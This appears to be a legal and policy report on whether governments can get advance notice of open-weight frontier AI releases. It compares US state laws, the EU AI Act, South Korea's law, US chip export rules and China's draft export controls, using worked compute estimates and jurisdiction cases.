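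### Distillation and the clause New York dropped

Distillation lets a developer benefit from another developer's computation by training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This can take much less computation than learning the same skills from raw text. Suppose one company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and another uses 5 trillion tokens of its output to train a student with 40 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the teacher's total, and neither threshold covers the student.

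ComplexDiscovery reported that the White House accused Moonshot of distillation in July 2026. The accusation does not establish how much Moonshot used another company's model to train K3. Even if it is true, the other company's computation would not count toward K3's total under SB 53, because that total is based on how the developer trained its own model.

New York's legislature had tried to cover distilled models. The RAISE bill it passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The definition also included any model distilled from such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, even if the distilled model did not reach 10^26 operations itself.

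Hochul's amendments of March 2026 removed the clause. It would have been useful against cheap copies of frontier models, but hard to apply. Officials would have needed to prove that the student model had learned from the teacher and that the teacher was a frontier model, even though the teacher's developer might keep its training compute secret. A model that gets a few percent of its training data from a teacher is also hard to classify.

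The June version of RAISE would also have limited the clause through its spending threshold, which placed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes RAISE as applying only where high capability comes with "very large training investments", which fits that version. A small laboratory whose only frontier model was a distilled one made for $6 million would have had no duties under the bill.

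### Models that other people modify

Altering published weights takes little computation. Fine-tuning K3 on a billion tokens would take about 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/160,000 of the US threshold.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) considers it unrealistic that a company fine-tuning someone else's model would reach 10^26 operations, and adds that only a "material" modification would count. IAPP counts only the computation the second company adds. But SB 53 includes the original training run in a model's total, so a state could argue that a material change to a model already above 10^26 produces another frontier model. The question matters only if somebody publishes the weights of a model that large. On IAPP's reading, a person who altered and republished that model would owe no notice.

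DeepSeek's R1 shows how much further training can change a model. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and Epoch says R1 matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model. Epoch treats V3 and R1 as one model when counting those above a threshold, because R1 did not involve a new large training run. It acknowledges that some variants could be significant in their own right. An official who wants warning of dangerous abilities would want notice of both models.

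### Would a capability test work better?

A law could apply to models that have dangerous capabilities, however much computation went into them. This would cover distilled and unusually efficient models and exempt large models that pose little danger. The voluntary federal review takes this approach, using the NSA's classified cyber benchmark.

Nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, so notice may come late. Suppose a developer finishes training on 1 September and plans to publish the weights on 1 October. Tests reveal a dangerous ability on 15 September, and the developer notifies the government the next day. The government gets 15 days' notice, a week less than the agency in the earlier example needs.

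A developer could also avoid the duty by not testing or by testing badly. A weak result may mean the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions and too little time.

Test scores are also too uncertain for a sharp cutoff. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7 (range 149.0 to 159.7) and Qwen3.7-Max 153.2 (range 150.8 to 160.4). If a law set its threshold at 155, neither developer could be confident which side its model was on. A general index is also a poor measure of a specific danger such as help with biological weapons, which would need its own test.

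Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by using compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what happens next. Anthropic's proposal works roughly this way. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes it as letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. The article contrasts this with the view of David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI and wants to address risks "in a targeted way". A capability test is arguably more targeted than a compute threshold because it singles out models with a particular dangerous ability. But Sacks also objects to the approval process, which would remain even with a better trigger.

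How well the combination works for open weights depends on the compute threshold. At 10^26, officials would probably test none of the models in the table. At 10^25, they would probably test Kimi K3, but DeepSeek V4 Pro might fall 3% below the threshold. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would include both, but officials would also receive more notices about harmless models.

The European Union can partly address models that fall just below the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the EU can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Officials could therefore include a distilled or unusually efficient model. To do so before the weights are public, they would still need to learn that the model exists and what it can do, and a developer below the threshold may have no duty to tell them.

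## Do notification duties bind developers in other countries?

Some notification duties cover foreign developers on paper, but a developer with no business or assets in the country can usually ignore them with little consequence. A duty is enforceable abroad only if the law's wording covers the developer, a court has jurisdiction over it, and the government can collect a penalty. The Commerce Department's draft rule under Executive Order 14110 did not cover most foreign developers. California's and New York's laws arguably do, but would be hard to enforce against them. The European Union and South Korea wrote their laws to cover foreign developers, and both require some of them to appoint a local representative.

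Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uploads the weights to a public site, where people in New York download them. The company earned $600 million last year, nearly all of it in China, and has no office, staff or bank account in the United States. It is above both the compute and the revenue thresholds, so the only open question is whether the duty applies to a company located abroad. A second case is a Chinese group that publishes a similar model but has $20 billion in revenue, American subsidiaries and American cloud customers. Both cases concern future models, since probably no leading open-weight model has used that much compute yet.

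### Whom do the US texts cover?

The draft federal rule applied only to a "covered U.S. person", so the Beijing company would not have had to report anything. An American subsidiary of the Chinese group would have had to report its own training run, but if the parent company trained the model in Beijing, neither company would have had to report it.

SB 53 has no such limit. It defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained or started to train a frontier model, wherever that person is. JD Supra expects California to apply the law to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it does with other laws when a business has sufficient contacts there, but the Beijing company sells nothing in California. California courts also presume that a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. The state could reply that offering weights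 to Californians is conduct in California, which is a reasonable but uncertain reading of "deploy".

New York's law covers frontier models only if they are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The National Law Review guide to the law adds that the location of a company's headquarters does not alone determine whether the law applies.

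The Beijing company developed its model in China. Once a New Yorker runs a downloaded copy, the model is operating in New York, but by then the weights are public. The transparency report is due before or at deployment, so a duty that began only when someone ran the model would come too late to give warning. New York would therefore need to show that the upload itself deployed the model in the state. It could argue that the definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying, and that the upload made the model available to everyone in New York.

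Registration is harder to impose because the requirement to file a disclosure statement depends on what the developer itself does in New York. New Yorkers running copies of its model would not be enough to trigger it. But the statement must list the developer's principal address and any offices in New York, which suggests that the legislature expected some registrants to have their headquarters elsewhere.

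New York's law may also not cover laboratories run by foreign governments. Its definition of "person" lists individuals and companies and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a foreign government's research institute could argue that it is not a person under the law. A state-owned company would have a weaker argument, because the definition includes companies without restricting who owns them.

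### Would an American court have jurisdiction?

A legislature can write a law that applies worldwide, but an American court still needs power over the defendant. Under the US Constitution, a company from outside the state must normally have "minimum contacts" with it, meaning links the company itself created, and the case must relate to those links.

The Supreme Court's decision in *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) would help the Beijing company. A British manufacturer had sold metal-cutting machines to the American market through a distributor, and one of them injured a worker in New Jersey. The Court ruled that New Jersey could not hear his case because the manufacturer had not directed its business at that state. A company that posts free weights for the whole world has arguably done even less to target New York. The decision is a less certain guide, though, because the justices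 who agreed on the result disagreed about the reasons.

States have a more helpful precedent in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). The federal appeals court that covers California let a Californian sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California over data it had allegedly taken from his phone during a purchase. Shopify argued that it treated California like everywhere else, but the court did not require the company to have singled out the state. However, the case involved a commercial transaction with a Californian, and a free download is a weaker connection to the state.

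If the Beijing company also sold hosted access to customers in New York, their payments would be good evidence that it did business there. If it uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York City, the state could cite its dealings with a New York firm. A judge might find that enough to show it did business in the state, or might treat the choice of site as incidental.

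The Chinese group would be easier to sue, but having subsidiaries in the United States does not automatically give American courts jurisdiction over the parent company. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue the German carmaker in California over events in Argentina just because it did business in California. New York would have a better case if the American subsidiary advertised the new model, helped customers install it or offered it on the group's cloud service, because the lawsuit would then concern the group's business in the state.

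A federal notification law could reach some foreign developers that state laws could not. For claims under federal law, a federal rule of procedure lets courts consider a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state's courts could hear the case. A foreign developer with a few customers in each of 30 states might therefore be beyond the reach of every state's courts but could still be sued in federal court.

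### Could the state collect a penalty?

If a New York court accepts jurisdiction over the Beijing company, the Attorney General must then deliver the court papers in China. Under the Hague Service Convention, China objects to delivery by mail and requires foreign plaintiffs to go through its central authority, which can take many months. If the company never appears, the New York court can enter a default judgment. But courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, and a Chinese court would be very unlikely to make an exception for New York.

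New York could still seize property within its reach. If an American cloud company owed the Beijing company a licensing fee, the state might be able to intercept the payment. The hypothetical company has no such income, so it would probably pay nothing unless it later entered the American market. The Chinese group has more to lose, because the state could use a judgment against the parent to seize the parent's shares in American subsidiaries and money that American customers owe it. The state usually couldn't seize the subsidiaries' own property, since they are separate companies.

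Collecting a penalty would not produce the missing notice and could only encourage the developer to file on time for its next release. A group with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay even New York's higher penalty for repeat violations. It would worry more about American customers and business partners who do not want to deal with a company that ignores court judgments.

Chinese law may also discourage a willing developer from filing. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether this covers a risk summary sent to Cal OES or DIGIT, but a cautious company might ask for permission first and might release the model before it gets an answer.

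### Has any foreign open-weight developer filed?

No public report names a foreign open-weight developer that has filed under SB 53 or registered in New York. SB 53 exempts California's confidential filings from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check them. New York will be easier to check, because DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

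Foreign developers that file nothing aren't necessarily breaking the law, because they may have nothing to file. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below SB 53's compute threshold, even though CAISI's tests found them far easier to hijack (trick into following an attacker's instructions) and jailbreak (get around their safeguards) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

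Safety frameworks offer some indirect evidence, because a large frontier developer covered by SB 53 must publish one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud an F for their safety frameworks, Z.ai a D-minus, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C-plus each. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud would probably have the most work to do if one of their future models crossed the threshold. Some developers outside China also scored poorly. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the companies with failing overall grades were DeepSeek, France's Mistral and America's xAI.

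Officials have not explained how they would pursue a company with no local presence. Infobae reported that a New York spokeswoman gave no details about action against developers that fail to register. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the Attorney General's new enforcement unit cannot seek penalties under it before then.

### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act avoids some of these doubts by focusing on where a developer supplies its model. Article 2 covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, whether or not they are established in the Union. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 3 includes models supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count uploading a model to a public repository for download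 as placing it on the market.

The Beijing company would therefore almost certainly be covered if it published its weights to promote its business. A hobbyist who released a model with no commercial purpose could argue that they were not covered, but few hobbyists can afford to train a model that large.

The duty to notify applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The provider can also argue that its model is an exception and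 poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it.

Developers have to plan large runs in advance, so the two weeks for giving notice can begin before training does. Suppose a developer commits on 1 March to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, trains the model over the spring and publishes the weights on 1 September. It knows on 1 March that the model will cross the threshold, so its notice is due by 15 March, 170 days before publication. No US state law in force requires comparable notice.

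The notice can also arrive after publication. Suppose another developer plans a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^25. On 25 August it decides to add a short round of reinforcement learning that will take the total over the threshold, and it publishes the weights on 1 September. Its notice is due by 8 September at the latest, a week after publication. The Commission could object that the developer had not acted "without delay", but the weights would already be public.

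Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes early notice as especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. Yet Article 52 does not expressly require the provider to include a release date or say that it will publish the weights. The Commission can ask for more information once it knows about the model. The notice does not itself require the developer to delay release, so the developer may publish before the Commission replies.

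A foreign developer might have another excuse for filing late. The Act defines a provider partly as one that places a model or system on the market. A company in Beijing could claim that it planned to serve only Chinese customers until it decided at the last minute to release worldwide. The Commission would probably be skeptical if the company had published every earlier model worldwide, but disproving the claim would take time.

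### Does the open-source exemption remove the duty?

The AI Act exempts some open-source developers from certain paperwork, but not from the duty to notify. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a license that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. Qualifying developers do not have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there.

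These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. Kimi K3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so it would fall under the notice duty even if its license met the definition of open source. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute was just under that threshold, so its developer would not have to give notice unless the actual figure was above it.

### A representative inside the Union

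Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative established in the Union before placing its model on the market. The provider gives this person or company a written mandate to:

- check that the provider has prepared the required technical documents and met its other duties;
- keep the documents available to the authorities for ten years after the model enters the market;
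- give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, the information it requests;
- cooperate with the authorities on any action they take.

A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This could warn the Office before a release, because the representative may learn that a model is coming while the provider is still preparing its documents. But a provider that has decided to ignore the Act will not appoint a representative.

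The Commission can write to the provider's representative in, say, Paris or Dublin instead of waiting for papers to pass through a ministry in Beijing. It may still be unable to collect a fine for breaking these rules, because the Act imposes the fine on the provider, which may keep no money in Europe.

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the Chinese group with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million. Moonshot's annual revenue is roughly $300 million, and 3% of that is $9 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. The Commission can enforce a fine through member states' courts, but it would need to find assets there. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this would be of limited use once people had copied the weights.

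The notice duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission fine providers of these models until a year later. There seems to be no public record of a Chinese developer notifying the Commission under Article 52, or of a fine for failing to do so. A developer could have notified in confidence, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that none has. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could show outsiders which developers the Commission knows about.

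### South Korea's domestic agent

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so the Act could apply to the Beijing company if people in Korea used its model.

The Act's implementing decree limits the safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute that also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company whose system meets these conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

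Article 32, which creates this duty, does not tie the submission to a release date or require a waiting period before release, so the ministry might not receive the results until after publication. It could receive them before then if the company finished its assessment early. Officials would probably learn more about the danger from these results than from an EU notice sent before training began.

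A foreign company with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a domestic agent if it is large enough. It meets the decree's size test if it has any of the following:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

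The agent submits safety results for the company and deals with the ministry. If the Beijing company earned its $600 million from AI services, it would easily pass the second test. But a laboratory that gives its weights away and sells almost nothing could escape the requirement, because people who run downloaded copies on their own machines may never appear in its user count.

The penalties are small. Failing to appoint an agent, or disobeying an order to correct a violation, can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, around $20,000. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so the lack of fines in 2026 is weak evidence of how many foreign companies have complied.

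| Law | Local representative for foreign developers | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York, RAISE Act | Contact people, who may be abroad | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | Required if the model has systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |
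| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Required above the size test | 30 million won | About 0.0001% |

### What happened when regulators confronted DeepSeek

Privacy regulators have tried to make a Chinese open-weight developer follow foreign rules. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. The authority said DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores.

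South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek. Its privacy regulator announced in February 2025 that the company had appointed legal representatives in the country and admitted to partly neglecting Korean data protection law. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there and restored them in April.

Both regulators had leverage because DeepSeek wanted people to use its app. Neither case stopped people in those countries from downloading the open weights and running the model without DeepSeek's servers. The cases concerned privacy, but they suggest that in a dispute over notification, a regulator could threaten the developer's hosted business and some companies would cooperate to save it.

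Other developers have responded to foreign rules by excluding territories from their licenses. Tencent's license for several of its Hunyuan models does not cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta, an American company, withheld rights to some of its Llama models from people and companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there may become the provider. That company would then have to give the notice, but it could not have done so before the weights were public. These licenses also do little to stop a criminal in Europe from downloading a copy.

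### Do domestic duties only hold back domestic developers?

Opponents of notification laws often argue that they burden American companies without changing what foreign ones do. They expect that the government would learn about releases from the developers most willing to cooperate, and that the next powerful open-weight model would come from China without notice.

A duty that reached only American developers would miss much of the open-weight activity that governments want to know about. A 2026 article in National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and Qwen was the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

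Restrictions on American models can also send customers to Chinese ones. After the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" would damage its own AI companies. A business that feared another suspension could download a Chinese model and keep using it regardless of what the US government did. A duty to send an office a confidential notice gives foreign customers much less reason to leave than the kind of order Macron was talking about, which cuts off their access.

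A domestic notification duty puts developers at a greater disadvantage if it includes a standstill. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer publish its report and its weights together, so complying takes staff time but need not delay a release. Under a 30-day standstill, an American open-weight developer might lose a month to a Chinese competitor with a similar model, and businesses that adopted the competitor's model in that month might not switch back.

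Existing state duties also resemble what leading American companies already did. The Washington think tank CSIS found that the more demanding state proposals had won little support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily created and published safety frameworks. The added burden on those companies is probably small. A Chinese company with no framework would have more to change, if California could make it comply.

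Supporters of wider duties reply that large foreign companies want access to American and European customers. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud services abroad and lists its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. It would have much more to lose from an open dispute with a regulator than the hypothetical Beijing company. A government could make notice a condition of selling hosted AI services, and a group that expected to release several models a year might choose to file rather than lose the market.

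That reply is persuasive for large groups, but much weaker for a laboratory that earns its money at home and publishes weights to build its reputation. Excluding that laboratory from the American market would do it little harm, because it has no customers there. Even for a large group, the threat works only before publication, since losing market access afterwards does not retrieve the weights. The duty would also need a lower compute threshold, because the threat of exclusion cannot compel notice of a model the law does not cover.

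Export controls are another way to reach developers abroad. According to National Law Review, a US rule from January 2025 extended US jurisdiction to some model weights trained anywhere in the world if the developer used facilities built around American AI chips. The developer did not need an office or customers in the United States. But the rule covered the weights of advanced closed models, not open ones, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule.

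Commerce has since attached conditions to chip sales. In January 2026 it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case, subject to nine certifications. For instance, cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. Commerce could presumably also ask buyers to promise advance notice of open-weight releases. A developer that broke the promise would risk its future supply of chips, which may matter more to it than a fine in New York. But the condition would not cover developers that used Chinese or smuggled chips, and Commerce would have trouble proving which chips were used to train a particular model.

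The competitive argument is therefore strongest against a long standstill that binds only domestic developers. It is weaker against a short confidential notice, which would burden developers little and still let officials learn about American open-weight releases. According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by National Law Review, American organizations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organizations released 35, while no other country had more than eight. Many of the American models were closed, so the count is weak evidence about open weights alone. Still, it suggests that a government able to get notice from both American and Chinese developers would hear about most important models, while one that could reach only its own companies would miss a large share.

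## Could someone other than the developer give the warning?

A developer in Beijing may be able to ignore a notification law in New York, but it rarely trains and publishes a large model on its own. It may rent chips from a cloud company, and it usually uploads the weights to another company's site. Its government may also want to know which technology is leaving the country. The cloud company, the hosting company or the government could learn of a release in advance. The cloud company would probably learn first, but it would know the least about the developer's plans for the model.

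### Cloud providers under Executive Order 14110

In section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110, the White House tried to learn about foreign developers through their American suppliers. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule for US companies that rent out computing power. The rule would require them to report whenever a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help malicious hackers. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

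Under the order, a foreign company that resold American cloud capacity would have to send the same information to its US supplier, which would pass it on to Commerce. The supplier would have to cut off any reseller that refused.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, a training run counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster large enough to meet the order's separate reporting threshold for clusters. Section 4.2(c) focused on hacking because its legal basis was a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, rather than the Defense Production Act.

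Commerce published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. The rule would have given providers 15 days to report a covered training run and required them to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Commerce took comments until late April but does not seem to have issued a final rule. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to write one.

The rule could have given early warning. If a Chinese developer had started a covered run on a US provider's machines on 1 March and published the weights on 1 September, a report on 16 March would have reached Commerce 169 days before publication.

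A cloud provider can work out the most computation a customer could have done from the number of chips and the length of the rental, but it may not be able to tell whether the customer trained one large model, ran hundreds of small experiments or answered users' questions. It also has no reason to know whether the customer will publish the weights. An official could guess from the customer's name, since a company that has published all its earlier models will probably publish the next one too.

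The duty would also have been easy to avoid. A developer could have used its own chips, rented from a company with no American supplier, or split the work between two providers so that neither saw the whole run. Many developers would not have needed to avoid it, because the threshold was so high. Kimi K3 probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a provider would not have had to report it.

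### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to these companies, but it was less clear whether they could rent the same computing power from a data center in a third country.

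Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The rule also covers companies from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. It binds data centers that already have the chips too, so a center in Japan that took on a large Chinese customer would need a license even if it had bought its chips years earlier.

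TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 16,000 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The time they need to reach the EU's threshold for stricter rules is therefore:

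10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days

Reaching the 10^26 threshold in the state laws would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times, because the chips process shorter numbers faster.

The license requirement therefore starts well below what a leading developer needs. If Kimi K3 took 1.9 × 10^25 operations, as roughly estimated above, training it in 90 days at the same efficiency would require about 6,100 H100s, eight times the limit. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and notes that an earlier rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license.

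### Is a license application notice of a model?

Commerce would learn from an application which Chinese company wanted a large amount of computing power, and where. The application should arrive before the company could use the chips, so perhaps months before it had a model to publish.

The supplier or the data center applies for the chip export license, and the application concerns hardware. Neither WilmerHale nor Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions any requirement to describe a model, give a release date or say whether the weights will be public. The customer might use the chips to run a model it has already released, or to train several models under one license.

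BIS reviews license applications case by case, so it could also, as with chip sales, approve them only if the customer promises to give notice before publishing any weights trained on the chips. The license would work much like a notification duty, and it would apply even to a developer outside the reach of American courts.

The better the rule works, the less BIS will hear from Chinese companies, because the rule is meant to keep them off these chips. If BIS refuses most applications, developers will train more of their models inside China on Chinese or smuggled chips, and no American supplier will know about those runs.

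The rule may still give Commerce a fairly good list of the Chinese companies that rent large clusters abroad, because data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a license. National Law Review (2026) gave 19 November as the scheduled date, so the deadline would be 17 February 2027, and Commerce could have the list by then. Exporters must also keep records of how a data center checks its customers and who owns them, which BIS could consult if it suspected that a company was missing from the list.

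The rule's drafters anticipated some evasion. According to Katten, the rule covers a customer in Singapore, for example, that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. It also adds together the capacity of separate data centers that work as a unit, so a developer could not stay under the limit by training one model across two linked sites with 700 chips each. The developer could instead try training at the first site for six months and then moving the unfinished model to the second, though it is debatable whether those sites are "linked".

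The rule has an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as the one a shop uses to suggest items to its customers. A company could claim this exception and train a language model instead, though the supplier would still have to tell BIS who the customer was and how much computing power it was getting.

The rule seems not to cover chips inside the United States, because it applies to exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese developer that rented a cluster in Virginia might not trigger it, although section 4.2(c) was meant for that kind of customer.

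The rule may not survive a legal challenge either. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority over cloud services. WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law and questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

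### Could hosting sites report or hold uploads?

Companies that host model weights, such as Hugging Face, learn about a release much later than cloud companies do, but they know for certain that the weights are about to become public. The California, New York and Illinois laws impose duties on developers but not on these hosts. A legislature could require a host to report a large upload before making it public, or to hold it for a set period.

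A duty to report would give much less time than the 22 days the agency in the earlier example needed. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to upload at a steady gigabit a second. A developer may keep the files private for a day or two while it checks them, but it could also publish them as soon as the upload finished.

A hold could provide those days, and it is the only option in which the site has the weights. Evaluators could therefore fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards and measure what it could do, without asking the developer for access. The agency had set aside 4 of its 22 days for getting access, so it might now need only 18.

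The law would have to specify which uploads to hold. A hosting site cannot tell a model's training compute from its files, so the threshold would probably have to be the number of parameters, which the site can count automatically. That threshold would catch large models that are harmless and miss small ones that are dangerous. The site would also have to separate new models from the many altered copies of old ones. A developer might upload encrypted files and publish the key later, so the site would need to refuse files it could not read.

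The bigger problem is that developers can publish elsewhere. Many Chinese developers already publish on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site run by Alibaba, as well as on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had to hold a model for 22 days, the developer could put it on ModelScope the same afternoon. Anyone could then copy it to a mirror, another server that offers the same files.

A developer doesn't need a hosting site to release a model. In 2023 the French company Mistral released models by posting BitTorrent links, which let people download files from one another's computers, so no single company could have held the files back.

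A hold in the United States would also invite a First Amendment challenge, because the government would be delaying publication before any court had found the material unlawful. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. A reporting duty without a hold would be easier to defend and would give developers less reason to leave, but it would usually give only a few hours' warning.

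### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government is much better placed to demand notice from Chinese developers because their staff and assets are mostly in China. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. They took comments until 15 November, according to *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》，增列部分人工智能、生物医药、光伏技术* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

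The draft would require a license to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three criteria. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft, core technology includes the model's weights, important intermediate versions, and source code.

| Criterion | Chinese models that meet it | Can the developer tell before release? |
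|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None by 20 October 2026 | Yes |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Yes |
| A place in the world's top ten on a public ranking | Depends on the ranking | Often not |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the parameter and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. ChinaTalk treats the three criteria as sufficient on their own. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, does the same and discusses training data as a separate ground for control. The lawyers' reading is probably safer, since they worked from the draft itself.

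Counting parameters works better here than counting computation because it includes Kimi K3, which the American state laws very probably don't cover. But a developer could avoid the rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is a weak source of warning because most models appear on public rankings only after their release. If the developer has already published the weights, the technology is in the public domain and the draft no longer covers it. The test would mainly help with a model that is first released as a hosted service, ranks highly, and later becomes open-weight.

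### Does publishing weights count as an export?

The Chinese text indicates that making AI technology open source counts as exporting it. The commerce ministry answered questions about the draft on the day it appeared, and IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces its answers. The ministry lists open-sourcing AI technology among the kinds of "technology export" that would qualify for automatic licenses or similar relief.

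The ministry separately says that it does not plan to control technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release. This exclusion covers published weights, but it would not cover a new model until its developer publishes it.

A developer does not need an export license to give foreign customers hosted access to a restricted model, through a website or programming interface, because the weights stay where they are. China's draft would therefore cover open-weight releases but not most hosted ones, while the American federal review reportedly does the opposite.

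A temporary duty to register has applied since 16 October, when the list was not yet final. Developers must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. The published categories don't name open-source release, but an open license allows people abroad to use the model. ChinaTalk adds that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

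Two companies seem to have read the duty that way. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state-media post of 22 October reporting that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. The post named no models, and state media have an interest in showing that the process is painless. If the post is accurate, at most six days passed between registration and publication, because the duty was only six days old.

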